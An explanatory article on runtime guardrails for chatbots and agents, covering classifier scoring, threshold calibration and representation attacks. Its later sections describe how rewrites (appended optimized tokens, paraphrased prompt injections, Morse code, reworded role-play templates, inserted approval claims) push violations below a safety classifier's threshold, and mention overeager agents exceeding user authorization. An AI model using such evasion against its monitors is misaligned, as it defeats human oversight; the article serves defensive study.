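# Representation attacks on safety classifiers and the robustness margin for runtime guardrails

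## How a runtime guardrail decides to allow or block

A runtime guardrail is a check that allows or blocks an input, an output or an action while an AI system is running. Developers put guardrails around chatbots, to stop requests for dangerous information, and around agents, which are language models that act through tools such as email, payment services or a computer's command line. In *SoK*, a survey of guardrails against misuse, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) distinguish guardrails that apply fixed rules from those that rely on a model. That model, called a safety classifier, reads a record of what is about to happen and produces a risk score. The guardrail blocks when the score reaches a fixed threshold, written θ.

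People outside the system can sometimes mount a representation attack, which changes what the classifier reads without changing the harmful act behind it. The robustness margin measures how many additional harmful acts such an attack can get past the threshold. Guardrails of this type now run on ordinary work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a coding agent whose tool calls go through a classifier by default on four of the company's subscription plans.

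### One decision from start to finish

Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, describes an assistant with two tools, one that sends email and one that transfers money. The assistant must obey three rules: never email personal data to anyone outside an approved list, keep each day's transfers to any one recipient under a cap, and send nothing after the user revokes its access.

Suppose an assistant drafts an email reply to a supplier's question about an invoice, and the reply includes an employee's home address and bank details. To send it, the assistant produces a tool call, a structured request that names the tool, the recipient and the body. The surrounding software holds the call before running it, because a sent email can't be recalled. The software writes the call out as text, usually with some of the preceding conversation, and passes the text to the classifier. If the classifier returns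 a score of 0.82 and the threshold θ is 0.6, the software discards the call, whereas it would have sent the email at a score of 0.59.

Whether an action is allowed can also depend on how the guardrail handles a classifier that times out or returns an unreadable answer. The guardrail in *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?* (2026) blocks the action in both cases, whereas Ray's experimental setup gives an unreadable answer a neutral score of 0.5, which would let the action through under any higher threshold. Guardrails also differ in what happens after a block. Some end the agent's run. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code returns the refusal to the agent with a reason and lets it try another approach, but stops the agent and turns to the user after three refusals in a row or twenty in total.

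### Where the score comes from

A fine-tuned text classifier is a language model, often a small one, further trained on labeled examples to output a probability for each label. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, a typical example, labels up to 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time as benign or malicious. "Malicious" here means an explicit attempt to override a model's instructions, so the classifier is not suited to other tasks such as finding bank details in an email.

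A judge is a general-purpose language model with a prompt that describes the policy and asks for a rating. Ray's judges answer with a whole number from 0 to 100, which the software divides by 100. The judge in OpenAI's *Jailbreak Detection* returns a confidence between 0 and 1, and the sample configuration flags anything at 0.7 or above. Developers can instead compute a score from the probabilities that the model assigns to "safe" and "unsafe" as its next word. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) found that this worked substantially better than using the model's stated number when the operator can tolerate very few false alarms.

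A linear probe works on activations, the internal numbers that the guarded model computes as it processes text. It turns them into a score with a single weighted sum, p = σ(w·ψ + b), where ψ is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labeled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. The guarded model already computes ψ, so the probe adds almost no computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model, compared with 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter model. The production system it describes at Anthropic runs a probe on every exchange, sends about 5.5% of traffic to a fine-tuned classifier, and blends the two scores for that traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that Google has also added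 probes to its deployed models. Because activations depend on the text, anyone who can alter the text can also alter a probe's score.

### The record and the act

The visible representation is whatever the classifier reads. The act is what happens in the world, such as a particular supplier receiving a particular employee's bank details. Developers differ in how much context they put in the visible representation. The judge in *Can Benign Skills* gets the original request, up to 20 earlier steps, the complete arguments of the call, a description of the tool and notes on its effects. Claude Code's classifier gets only the user's messages and the bare tool calls. Anthropic strips out the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a call, and strips out tool results because hostile text usually enters through them. When its engineers restored both, the classifier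 did worse on a test set of overeager actions, which go beyond what the user authorized.

The same action can be represented in many ways. *ToolRosetta* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) took actions from two agent benchmarks and rewrote each one as a Python call and as a shell command, without changing the action or involving an attacker. On one benchmark, the shell form raised the share of harmless actions blocked by 21 to 47 percentage points for four of five specialized guards. The rate for the fifth, *StepGuard* (2026), did not change. These mistakes are annoying, but they err on the side of caution. A smaller open guard became more permissive by five points, which is the kind of shift an attacker would look for.

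### Counting the errors

A violation is an input that truly breaks the policy, and a compliant input is one that does not. The counts below come from an invented example in which two classifiers score the same 100 violations and 100 compliant emails. Each classifier uses only three score values to keep the arithmetic short.

| Score | A: violations | A: compliant | B: violations | B: compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
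| 0.9 | 70 | 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 80 | 0 | 70 |

With θ at 0.5, the guardrail blocks everything in the top two rows. Using classifier A, it lets through 10 of the 100 violations (a 10% miss rate) and blocks 20 of the 100 compliant emails (a 20% false-block rate). The usual terms in papers are "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate", with "recall" for the share of violations caught. Raising θ to 0.9 cuts A's false-block rate to zero but increases its miss rate to 30%. Raising a threshold can reduce false blocks but never misses, and the reverse is true of lowering it.

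The two rates have different denominators, so small percentages are easy to misread. If one email in a thousand is a violation, even a guardrail that catches every violation will block about ten harmless emails for each one it catches if its false-block rate is 1%.

The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) frontier is the lowest false-block rate attainable at each miss rate with the information the classifier has. Ray takes the best rule from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics. The rule ranks each possible reading by how much more often it occurs among violations than among compliant inputs, then blocks from the highest ratio downward. When no cut-off gives the target miss rate exactly, it blocks readings at the boundary with a fixed probability. If the score rises with that ratio, as it does for A and B, thresholds on the score give points on the frontier, and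 randomizing at the boundary gives the points between them. No post-processing of the same information can get below the frontier. Richer information can lower it in principle, but a real classifier may use that information poorly, as Anthropic's experience with fuller transcripts suggests.

AUC, the area under the ROC curve, summarizes this trade-off in one number, the chance that a randomly chosen violation scores higher than a randomly chosen compliant input, with ties counting half. A and B both have an AUC of 0.92, and their frontiers coincide between miss rates of 10% and 20%. They differ at the extremes, where guardrail operators tend to work. An operator willing to block at most 1% of compliant email can run A at θ = 0.9 and catch 70% of violations. With B, any threshold that catches violations also blocks at least 10% of compliant email. An operator who must catch every violation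 would prefer B, which requires blocking 30% of compliant email, whereas A requires blocking all of it.

Real classifiers with similar AUCs can also perform very differently at a given threshold. On one benchmark of malicious instructions, two of Ray's judges each had an AUC of 0.92 and an average miss rate of 7%, but one blocked 25% of compliant items and the other 56%. (There were only 17 compliant items, so the size of the gap is uncertain.) Meta's original Prompt Guard had an AUC of 0.987 and the smaller version of its successor had 0.995, yet at a 1% false-block rate the original caught 21.2% of attacks and the newer model 88.7%. OpenAI lists an AUC of 0.928 for its default judge, but a recall of zero at a 1% false-block rate. As Classifier B suggests, this can happen when more than 1% of compliant inputs share the top score, because any threshold that meets the 1% limit then blocks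 nothing.

Asking a judge to reason before it answers can make it miss more violations when the false-block rate must stay low. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning raised overall accuracy, but at a 1% false-block rate their fine-tuned safety classifier caught 13.8% of violations with reasoning and 40.0% without. Reasoning pushed scores toward 0 or 1, even when the judgment was wrong. The "unsafe" score for one harmless input rose from 9% to 99% as the chain of reasoning grew.

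AUC also doesn't depend on where θ is set. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept a probe and its threshold fixed while the underlying model was updated. Across 18 comparisons, the largest rise in the false-block rate was from 1.01% to 15.12%, while no AUC changed by more than 0.0058. If every score rises by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, but more compliant inputs can cross the threshold. Ray recommends stating the requirement as an operating point, such as a false-block rate of at most 10% at a miss rate of 5%.

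### Two meanings of calibration

Threshold calibration means choosing θ from a sample so that an error rate meets a target. In several of their tests, Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold so that the classifier refused 0.1% of the chatbot conversations in WildChat. An operator more worried about missed violations can instead choose θ from a sample of known violations. Conformal calibration adds a guarantee on the miss rate, provided the sample and the later cases are interchangeable.

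Scores have probability calibration when they match the share of emails that are violations. For example, about 80% of the emails that score 0.8 should be violations. Neither kind of calibration guarantees the other. Halving every score and θ leaves the guardrail's decisions unchanged, but the scores can no longer be read as probabilities. A and B both come close to probability calibration on the emails in the table. Half of the emails at 0.5 are violations for either classifier, and at 0.9 the share is 100% for A and 89% for B. Yet with the same θ of 0.5, A has a miss rate of 10% and B has a miss rate of zero.

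Probability calibration also depends on how common violations are. If the same kinds of email appear in traffic where one in a thousand is a violation, an email that A scores at 0.5 has a 0.1% chance of being a violation. The miss rate and the false-block rate do not change. So the error rates for a cut-off of 0.7 on a judge's stated confidence are unknown until somebody measures them on relevant data.

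### Rules that need no score

Some rules in a policy need no classifier. To enforce the assistant's spending cap, the guardrail keeps a running total for each recipient and day, and blocks any transfer that would push the total over the cap. With a cap of $1,000 and $800 already sent, it blocks a $300 transfer whatever explanation comes with it. The revocation rule needs only a flag that flips once. Ray proves that a guardrail can enforce rules like these exactly, blocking every violation and nothing else, as long as the facts it checks are right (the daily cap, for instance, needs a clock the agent cannot tamper with). *LeanGuard* (2026) applies the same idea to customer-service agents, with rules that reject a tool call with a missing field, the cancellation of a flight that has already left, or a change to a booking without the customer's confirmation.

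Part of the email rule can be checked by looking up the supplier on the approved list. Deciding whether the body contains personal data takes judgment, because a sentence can identify someone without including a name or number. One of Ray's judges separated violations of this rule from compliant emails with an AUC of 0.98 on a small hand-made set.

Judging whether an action is permitted seems to be harder than recognizing that it is dangerous. Anthropic's full pipeline blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses its engineers examined, the classifier had recognized the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. Guardrails can also flag permitted actions. Of 307 harmless cases that *StepGuard* wrongly flagged, 43.6% were legitimate uses of sensitive tools.

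It makes sense, then, to settle as many decisions as possible with exact rules. Claude Code applies explicit prohibitions before the classifier runs, according to Anthropic's configuration guide, and read-only tools skip the classifier, so only the remaining actions depend on a score.

That remainder is where a representation attack can work. Rewording the text that a judge reads can change the judge's score, but it doesn't affect a running total. Suppose the operator can tolerate missing 5% of the emails that leak personal data, and has picked θ so that the guardrail misses exactly 5% of them on ordinary traffic. If an attacker gets even a few more of these emails below θ, the miss rate exceeds 5%. To withstand the attack, the operator would have to start from a lower miss rate and accept that the guardrail will block more compliant email. The operator must therefore decide how much safety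 margin to keep against someone trying to lower the score.

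## Setting the threshold on data no attacker has touched

An operator who wants to miss at most 5% of violations has to choose the threshold θ from examples. The usual method, benign calibration, uses data that no attacker has altered. These examples can be compliant inputs or violations. Compliant inputs are far easier to collect, but the operator can use them only to control the rate of false blocks. To control the miss rate, the operator needs a sample of violations.

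### Calibrating on compliant inputs

Suppose the operator of the email assistant wants to block at most 5% of compliant emails. The operator scores a sample of them and sets θ at roughly the 95th percentile. To set θ more carefully, the operator adds one to the number of emails in the sample, multiplies by the 5% target, rounds down to a whole number j, and puts θ just above the j-th highest score. With 100 emails, j is 5. θ has to be above that score because the guardrail also blocks scores equal to θ, and many emails can share a score.

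This calculation uses no violations, so it doesn't limit the miss rate. The two invented classifiers from the previous section each scored 100 violations and 100 compliant emails. The rule sets θ just above 0.5 for classifier A and just above 0.9 for classifier B. Both meet the 5% target, but A misses 30% of violations and B misses all of them.

Real classifiers differ almost as much. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) compared several at thresholds that each stopped 5% of harmless conversations. In one test, GPT-4.1 played an attacker trying to draw harmful answers out of a GPT-5 model instructed to be unusually compliant. The user saw a harmful answer in 3.8% of the attack conversations when WildGuard was the classifier, and in 59.1% when it was a version of Llama Guard 3 that also read the conversation history. On attacks written by people, WildGuard's figure was 62.9%,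 again with 5% of harmless conversations stopped.

Operators still set thresholds on data no attacker has touched, partly because it is easier to get. Zhang and colleagues point out that a chatbot developer collects harmless conversations through normal use, whereas malicious ones take deliberate work and some knowledge of attack techniques. Cunningham and colleagues set their WildChat threshold on unattacked data.

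### Calibrating on violations

To control misses, the operator collects n violations, scores them, and picks a target miss rate τ for a single decision. Ray's rule then has two steps:

1. Compute k = ⌊(n + 1)τ⌋, which means multiplying n + 1 by τ and rounding down.
2. Set θ to the k-th smallest of the n scores. If k is 0, block everything.

With n = 99 and τ = 0.05, (n + 1)τ is 5, so θ is the fifth smallest score and four of the 99 violations fall below it. With n = 17, the product is 0.9, which rounds down to 0, so the guardrail blocks everything. The rule needs at least 1/τ − 1 violations to give a usable threshold, which is 19 for a 5% target.

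With the 100 violations in the invented example, the threshold is again the fifth smallest score, which is 0.1 for A and 0.5 for B. A then blocks every email, so B is now clearly the better choice, though it was useless when the operator calibrated on compliant emails.

The rule relies on exchangeability, the assumption that calibration and deployment examples could trade places without changing their joint distribution. If the next violation is exchangeable with the 99 in the sample, it is equally likely to hold any position when the operator sorts all 100 by score. The guardrail misses it only if it scores below the fifth-lowest of the other 99, which puts it among the five lowest of the 100. Without ties, the probability of a miss is 5/100, or k/(n + 1) in general, which is never more than τ. Ties can only lower that probability, because the guardrail blocks a score equal to θ. *A Gentle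 Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) gives the standard proof.

This is a special case of a more general method. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, allow any bounded loss that can't rise as the setting becomes more cautious. For a guardrail, the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, and their method picks the highest θ that satisfies

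(misses in the sample + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ τ.

The extra 1 in the numerator counts the next, unseen violation as a miss. With 99 violations and a 5% target, the sample can therefore contain at most four misses, the same answer as before. The condition on the loss is essential because Angelopoulos and colleagues construct losses that sometimes rise with caution, and for these the method's actual error can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible. Misses satisfy the condition, since lowering θ never turns a caught violation into a miss.

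The argument uses only the order of the scores, so it holds whatever their distribution and even if they aren't calibrated as probabilities. It also holds for a bad classifier, which blocks more compliant inputs than a good one at the same miss rate. The operator still has to get two things right.

The operator must freeze the classifier before using the calibration sample. A model trained on the violations in that sample would probably score them higher than new ones, so θ would be too high and the guardrail's miss rate on new violations would exceed τ.

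The violations in the sample must also be exchangeable with those that occur once the guardrail is in use. Ray requires this only among violations, so violations can become more or less common without affecting the result. A change in the kind of violation can affect it, though. If nearly all the leaks in the sample involve home addresses, the threshold may do badly on leaks of bank details. Independent draws from one stable source are exchangeable. To approximate this, Zhang and colleagues suggest choosing red teams (people hired to attack the system) at random from a pool and calibrating on what they produce. The result then covers later attackers drawn from the same pool, but not someone who studies the finished guardrail and rewrites inputs to get below its threshold.

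### What the guarantee averages over

The 5% in the example is a marginal guarantee, which means it holds on average over both the random draw of the calibration sample and the next violation. An operator usually draws only one sample. If that sample happens to contain few hard-to-detect violations, θ will be too high, and the miss rate will stay above 5% until somebody recalibrates.

For scores drawn independently from a continuous distribution, *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) describes the operator's true miss rate as one draw from a Beta distribution. If the threshold is the fifth smallest of 99 scores, that distribution has a mean of 5% and a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration samples would give a true miss rate above 5%, and nearly one in ten would give a rate above 8%.

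A larger sample narrows the spread. Angelopoulos and colleagues calibrated a model that marks polyps in medical images so that it would miss 10% of polyp pixels on average. They repeated this over 1,000 random splits of the data, using 1,000 images for calibration each time. The miss rate averaged 9.87% with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, some of which came from the choice of test images.

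An operator can also ask for a stronger guarantee. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) describes thresholds that keep the true error rate within the target for all but a small fraction of calibration samples. One way to set such a threshold is to use the same rule with a smaller τ, but this requires independent draws, not just exchangeable ones (*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). In the example, using the second smallest score instead of the fifth smallest gives the operator about 96% confidence that the miss rate is at most 5%. The average miss rate drops to 2%, but more compliant emails get blocked. A guarantee at 95% confidence also needs at least 59 violations in the calibration sample, instead of 19.

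The guarantee averages over kinds of violation too. Suppose one leak in ten involves bank details and the rest involve home addresses. A guardrail that misses 2% of the address leaks and 32% of the bank leaks still has an overall miss rate of 5%. Calibrating each kind separately fixes this, and *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* proves the method valid for any finite number of groups. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) applies it to the fields of a tool call. It sets a threshold and a risk budget for each role a field can play, and pools the roles it can't certify individually. Each group needs its own sample, so a 5% target takes 19 violations per group. The groups can't be narrowed to single inputs, because when inputs vary continuously, any method that guarantees the rate for every input is too uninformative to be useful.

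The rate's denominator also matters. *CORA* (2026), a guardrail for agents that operate a phone, limits the harmful actions it allows to a set share of all proposed actions, for example 1%. If 0.5% of proposed actions are harmful, a guardrail that allows everything meets that target. A limit on the miss rate is much stricter because it counts the allowed actions as a share of harmful actions only.

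### From one decision to a whole episode

Agents usually make many decisions in a row, and one missed violation can make the episode unsafe. Let H be the number of decisions in an episode and δ the probability of an unsafe episode that the operator will tolerate. Ray sets the target for each decision to τ = δ/H, so a violation gets through at any given step with probability at most δ/H. By the union bound, the probability that at least one violation gets through over H steps is no more than the sum of the probabilities for each step, which is at most δ. The steps don't have to be independent, but the violations at every step must be exchangeable with those in the calibration sample.

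Longer episodes require more violations to set a usable threshold. With δ = 0.10 and H = 20, the target for each decision is 0.5%, and the operator needs at least 199 violations, compared with nine for a single decision with the same δ.

The rarer violations are, the more overcautious this bound is. If all 20 steps are violations and the guardrail misses each independently with probability 0.5%, the chance of an unsafe episode is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 9.5%, so the bound is nearly exact in this worst case. Ray measured 9.51% in a simulation with 20 decisions per episode and a 10% target. But if each step has a 5% chance of being a violation, the chance of an unsafe episode falls to about 0.5%, and the operator is blocking far more than the 10% target requires.

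Ray also describes treating each episode as a single example, which avoids dividing by H. For each recorded episode, the operator finds the lowest score among its violations, or uses infinity if it has none. The guardrail lets at least one violation through exactly when this lowest score is below θ, so the operator can apply the order-statistic rule to the lowest scores, with n as the number of episodes and δ in place of τ. With δ = 0.10, nine episodes of any length are enough for a usable threshold.

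Whole episodes must then be exchangeable with later ones, including in their length, their mix of tasks and how the agent behaves after a block. The last condition is hard to meet because recordings made without a guardrail don't show what the agent would have tried after being blocked. Somebody also has to find and label every violation in every recording.

Zhang and colleagues apply the same idea to chatbot conversations. A conversation counts as a failure if the user sees a harmful answer before the guardrail ends it. Turns within a conversation can depend on each other in any way, so an attacker can adapt from one message to the next. Zhang and colleagues calibrate only on malicious conversations, so the result limits the share of attacks that succeed. If they had calibrated on all traffic and 1% of it was malicious, a guardrail that never intervened would have met a 5% failure target.

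They found no violations of the guarantee across 78 combinations of dataset, setting and classifier, and in one of these they repeated the test with as few as 15 calibration conversations. But a guardrail that ends every conversation immediately also satisfies the guarantee, and with 15 calibration conversations the rule prescribes this for any target below 1/16, or 6.25%. The absence of violations is therefore less informative than how many harmless conversations the guardrail stopped. Using the classifier's score alone generally stopped more of them than methods that also measured how unusual the text was compared with ordinary conversations.

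### What the guarantees cost in practice

Ray calibrated 23 judges on material from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in the data that an agent reads. The 97 compliant items were users' instructions, and the 35 violations were the attackers' goals. Every judge scored all 132 strings. Treating each decision as its own episode, Ray then split the data into two halves 500 times, each time choosing θ on one half and measuring the error rates on the other.

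At δ = 0.05, every judge's threshold blocked everything. Half of 35 violations is 17 or 18, which is too few for a 5% target, so even a perfect judge would have blocked everything.

At δ = 0.10 the rule uses the lowest score among the violations in the calibration half as the threshold. With this threshold, Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, missed 1.0% of violations but blocked 78.0% of compliant strings (95% interval 66% to 90%). The miss rate is so far below 10% probably because several violations shared the lowest scores. At δ = 0.20 the model missed 13.8%, but the upper confidence limit was 26.4%, so the sample was too small to confirm that the model met the target. Across all 23 judges and four targets, the measured miss rate never exceeded the target. But 24 of the 92 results came from blocking everything, and in another 42 the upper confidence limit was above the target.

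The 78% figure is a poor guide to the downside of calibration in general, because the judges received only bare instructions, and an attacker's goal can read like an ordinary request when its source isn't shown. In a separate test, Ray gave judges 123 pairs of identical tool calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A 7-billion-parameter judge ranked the unauthorized call as riskier 96.7% of the time, counting ties as half.

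On Ray's hand-made set of 60 tool calls, all three judges kept their average miss rate below the 10% target, so their difference in quality appeared only in how many compliant actions they blocked. The 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 3%, a 3-billion-parameter judge blocked 58%, and a half-billion-parameter judge, whose scores were close to random, blocked all of them.

A threshold that limits false blocks can also miss many attacks. Punjabi's *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests* tested five classifiers (Granite Guardian, WildGuard, OpenAI Moderation, ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 4) on harmless paraphrases of 150 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench-Hard, two collections of prompts that tend to look riskier than they are. At their default thresholds, the classifiers rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases. The rates would presumably be lower on everyday traffic,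 but the range shows that a default threshold is a poor guide to how often a classifier will block harmless prompts.

Punjabi's remedy, Paraphrase-Conformal Calibration, gives each prompt its own threshold. It assumes that a harmless prompt is exchangeable with its harmless paraphrases, so its score is equally likely to take any rank among theirs. If that holds, a guardrail that blocks only prompts ranking in the top tenth will block a harmless one at most a tenth of the time. The same argument works for violations, but it uses the low end of their scores instead of the high end of the harmless ones.

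With this method, the false-block rate fell to between 11% and 23%, but detection fell too. On JailbreakBench, a benchmark of attacks on chatbots, the classifiers had caught between 36% and 100% of attacks. After calibration, Llama Guard 4 caught 42% and the other four caught 10% to 14%, roughly the rate at which the calibrated classifiers blocked harmless prompts. At least on prompts that look risky, much of their detection at the default thresholds seems to have depended on blocking a lot of harmless text.

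An operator with both compliant and violating samples can check whether a classifier is good enough before deploying it. The compliant sample gives the lowest θ that keeps false blocks within their target, and the violations give the highest θ that keeps misses within theirs. If the first value is above the second, the operator needs a better classifier, more data or a looser target. If it is below, the operator has some room to lower θ, which they will need if they expect attacks.

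## How a rewrite changes the score but not the act

Ray gives a formal model of a representation attack, with a budget ρ that limits how much of the visible representation the attacker can change.

### What the attacker can change

Let z be the record the classifier would normally read. In Ray's model the attacker may replace z with any other record z′ that satisfies

d(z, z′) ≤ ρ,

where d is some measure of distance between records. The attacker knows the scoring function and the threshold θ, and can adapt the rewrite from one step of an episode to the next. The proposed action, its effect and its true label stay fixed, so an action that broke the policy before the rewrite still breaks it afterward.

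When an assistant is about to email an employee's bank details to a supplier, the attacker leaves the recipient and body unchanged, so the software sends the same email. But the record the guardrail reads may also contain the supplier's earlier message or a web page the assistant has read, and outsiders can write in both. Ray's example of an attacker's budget is a cap on the number of tokens an attacker can insert into the field that holds a tool's output. A guardrail that leaves tool results out of the record, as Claude Code's does, gives outsiders fewer places to write.

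An attacker may know the classifier, because many guardrails run on models that anyone can download. Bassani and Sanchez (2025), in *On Guardrail Models’ Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, counted about 1.26 million downloads of Llama Guard 3 8B by February 2025. An attacker can run the same model on their own computer and try rewrites until one scores low enough to pass.

Whether a rewrite leaves the act unchanged depends on what the guardrail checks. A tool call does the same thing whatever the surrounding text says. But some guardrails check text that another model will read and obey, and rewriting that text can weaken the attack. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) tested rewrites of 91 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a document so that a model reading it will follow them. A language model wrote four paraphrases of each injection, and Biswas kept whichever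 one a detector scored lowest. The miss rate rose from 59% to 99% for Meta's Prompt Guard 2 and from 65% to 87% for ProtectAI-v2.

The paraphrases also worked less often against a small target model, succeeding 15.4% of the time when chosen against Prompt Guard 2 and 19.8% when chosen against ProtectAI-v2, compared with 38.5% for the original injections. After rewriting, about one injection in six both passed the detector and worked. That is lower than in the larger set of unrewritten injections from which these came, where 23% passed Prompt Guard 2 and worked, and 29% passed ProtectAI-v2 and worked. An attacker would therefore do better to rewrite only the injections that the detector catches. In Ray's terms, a paraphrase that no longer works isn't a representation attack, because the act has changed.

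### Choosing a distance

Ray's definition works with any distance d, but the choice matters. The simplest is the number of inserted tokens, which an operator can count and limit by truncating a field. However, the count is a poor predictor of the effect on the score. Bassani and Sanchez used an optimizer with access to each model's internals to choose tokens to append to 100 unsafe prompts. With one token, the 15 models they tested missed 44.5% of the prompts on average, with individual rates from 8% to 97%. With four tokens, every model missed at least 81%.

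Even a small budget allows far more rewrites than anyone can test. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁸⁰ ways to fill 16 positions. Trying a few insertions can show that a classifier is vulnerable at that budget, but not that it is safe.

Another option is to measure a rewrite by the number of characters or words it changes. Misspelling a keyword is a small edit that keeps the meaning, but inserting "not" can reverse it, and changing one digit of an account number can send the money to someone else. A paraphrase can replace almost every word and keep the meaning. A cap on edit distance therefore limits only how much of the text the attacker changes, and a separate requirement that the act and label stay fixed has to rule out edits that change the meaning.

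Ideally, d would measure the change in meaning directly, but that requires deciding when two texts mean the same thing. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, for this and tested it on 1,379 sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted a pair as equivalent if its average rating was at least 4. Only 64% of the pairs that the model labeled equivalent met this standard, and it found 57% of all the equivalent pairs. When they kept only the model's most confident labels, 92% of the pairs labeled equivalent were correct, but the model found just 6.5% of all the equivalent pairs.

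In one of Pinneri and Louizos's examples, an instruction to let nobody in is paraphrased as an instruction to prevent unauthorized access. Llama Guard 3 8B put the probability that the text was safe at 0.21 for the original and 0.90 for the paraphrase. They present this as instability, but the paraphrase is arguably a milder instruction, in which case the score should have changed.

Bassani and Sanchez had the same problem when they wanted indirect versions of unsafe prompts, with euphemisms and metaphors in place of explicit words. Automatic methods often changed the meaning, so they wrote the variants by hand. Biswas runs the rewritten text and checks whether it still works, which avoids judging meaning but requires an observable outcome. A budget stated in inserted tokens is clear about what it covers, while one stated in "paraphrases with the same meaning" is closer to what attackers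 do but is subject to errors in judging meaning.

### Score collision

The operator's options for dealing with a successful rewrite depend on its new score. Ray uses the term "score collision" for a rewritten violation that scores like a compliant input. In Ray's worked example, adding a claim of prior approval to an email that leaks personal data makes it score like an ordinary email.

Consider classifier A from the invented example, with θ at 0.5. Suppose an attacker rewrites 30 of the 70 violations that scored 0.9.

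If all 30 drop to 0.4, a score that no compliant email receives, the miss rate rises from 10% to 40%. The operator can fix this by lowering θ to 0.4, which blocks no additional compliant emails. If the 30 drop to 0.1 instead, the miss rate also rises to 40%, but the 30 share that score with 80 compliant emails, and any threshold low enough to catch them blocks every email.

Bassani and Sanchez translated 100 safe and 100 unsafe prompts into Morse code and tested them on two versions of Granite Guardian 3, a guard model from IBM. The 8-billion-parameter version let all 200 through and the 2-billion-parameter version blocked all 200, so neither version's decision depended on what the prompts asked for. Such an encoding is useful to an attacker only if the model behind the guardrail can decode it, and Bassani and Sanchez cite earlier work showing that general-purpose language models sometimes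 can.

### The shortcuts that classifiers learn

Collisions are possible because a classifier learns whatever separates violations from compliant inputs in its training data. Some of the features it learns are shortcuts, which usually accompany violations but don't make them violations. A shortcut can work well on ordinary data, but an attacker removes the feature while keeping the violation.

Biswas designed an experiment that varied payload and structure to find out which features prompt-injection detectors rely on. The payload was either an instruction with harmful wording or a harmless-sounding instruction that diverts the model from its task, for example by making it answer in another language. Each instruction appeared both on its own and inside a document. Placing it inside a document makes it an indirect injection, so a detector that responds to injection itself should score the embedded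 version higher. The table shows the mean scores.

| Detector | Harmless wording, alone | Harmless wording, in a document | Harmful wording, alone | Harmful wording, in a document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI-v2 | 0.523 | 0.070 | 0.226 | 0.086 |
| Prompt Guard 2 86M | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.105 | 0.072 |
| Prompt Guard 2 22M | 0.049 | 0.003 | 0.056 | 0.012 |

Embedding the text in a document lowered the mean score in five of the six comparisons, and in the sixth the score rose only from 0.001 to 0.005. Biswas concludes that the detectors respond to harmful content instead of injection structure. This fits the larger Prompt Guard model, which scored harmful wording higher whether it was alone or embedded, and scored harmless wording near zero. It fits ProtectAI-v2 less well, since that detector scored the harmless wording higher than the harmful wording when each stood alone, and the surrounding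 document seems to be what weakens its detection.

To test whether length alone lowers the score, Biswas surrounded the harmless-sounding instructions with up to 600 characters of either a coherent, benign document or neutral padding. ProtectAI-v2's mean score was 0.007 with 600 characters of coherent text and 0.600 with the same amount of padding. Biswas had set this detector's threshold at 0.028, so only the mean with padding was above it. Prompt Guard 2 doesn't react to this payload, so its score stayed near zero in both conditions, as expected.

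The result rules out length as the explanation for ProtectAI-v2. It also illustrates the difficulty with distance, because the two insertions are equally large under a budget measured in characters but move the score in opposite directions.

Detectors also use vocabulary as a shortcut. Biswas set each detector's threshold so that it flagged about 1% of ordinary harmless prompts, then tested harmless prompts containing words that are common in injections. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 46% of them, the larger Prompt Guard model flagged 19%, and the smaller one flagged 13%. Biswas also trained a new detector on standalone prompts, and it flagged nearly every document from an unfamiliar domain because it had learned to tell domains apart.

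A classifier can also look robust because it treats odd spelling as a sign of danger. The four Granite Guardian models in Bassani and Sanchez's study missed at most 7% of unsafe prompts with misspelled or disguised keywords, far fewer than the other 11 models. But when Bassani and Sanchez replaced letters with similar-looking symbols in safe prompts, the Granite models flagged 92% to 99% of them, so at least part of their apparent robustness came from this shortcut. Attackers can also trigger false alarms deliberately. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) made imperceptible changes to harmless images and got guard models to reject them in up to 84% of attempts.

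Familiar phrasing, like odd spelling, can change a guard model's score without changing what the prompt asks for. Granite Guardian 3 2B caught every unsafe prompt that Bassani and Sanchez placed in a published role-play template, but it also flagged every safe prompt in the template, apparently because it had learned to recognize the template. They then reworded the template while keeping its logic. When they chose the most effective version for each prompt, the model missed 98% of the unsafe prompts. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar pattern in ten guard models, all of which did worse on new prompts than on prompts from public benchmarks. One model's accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8%. Young suggests that benchmark prompts may have been in the training data.

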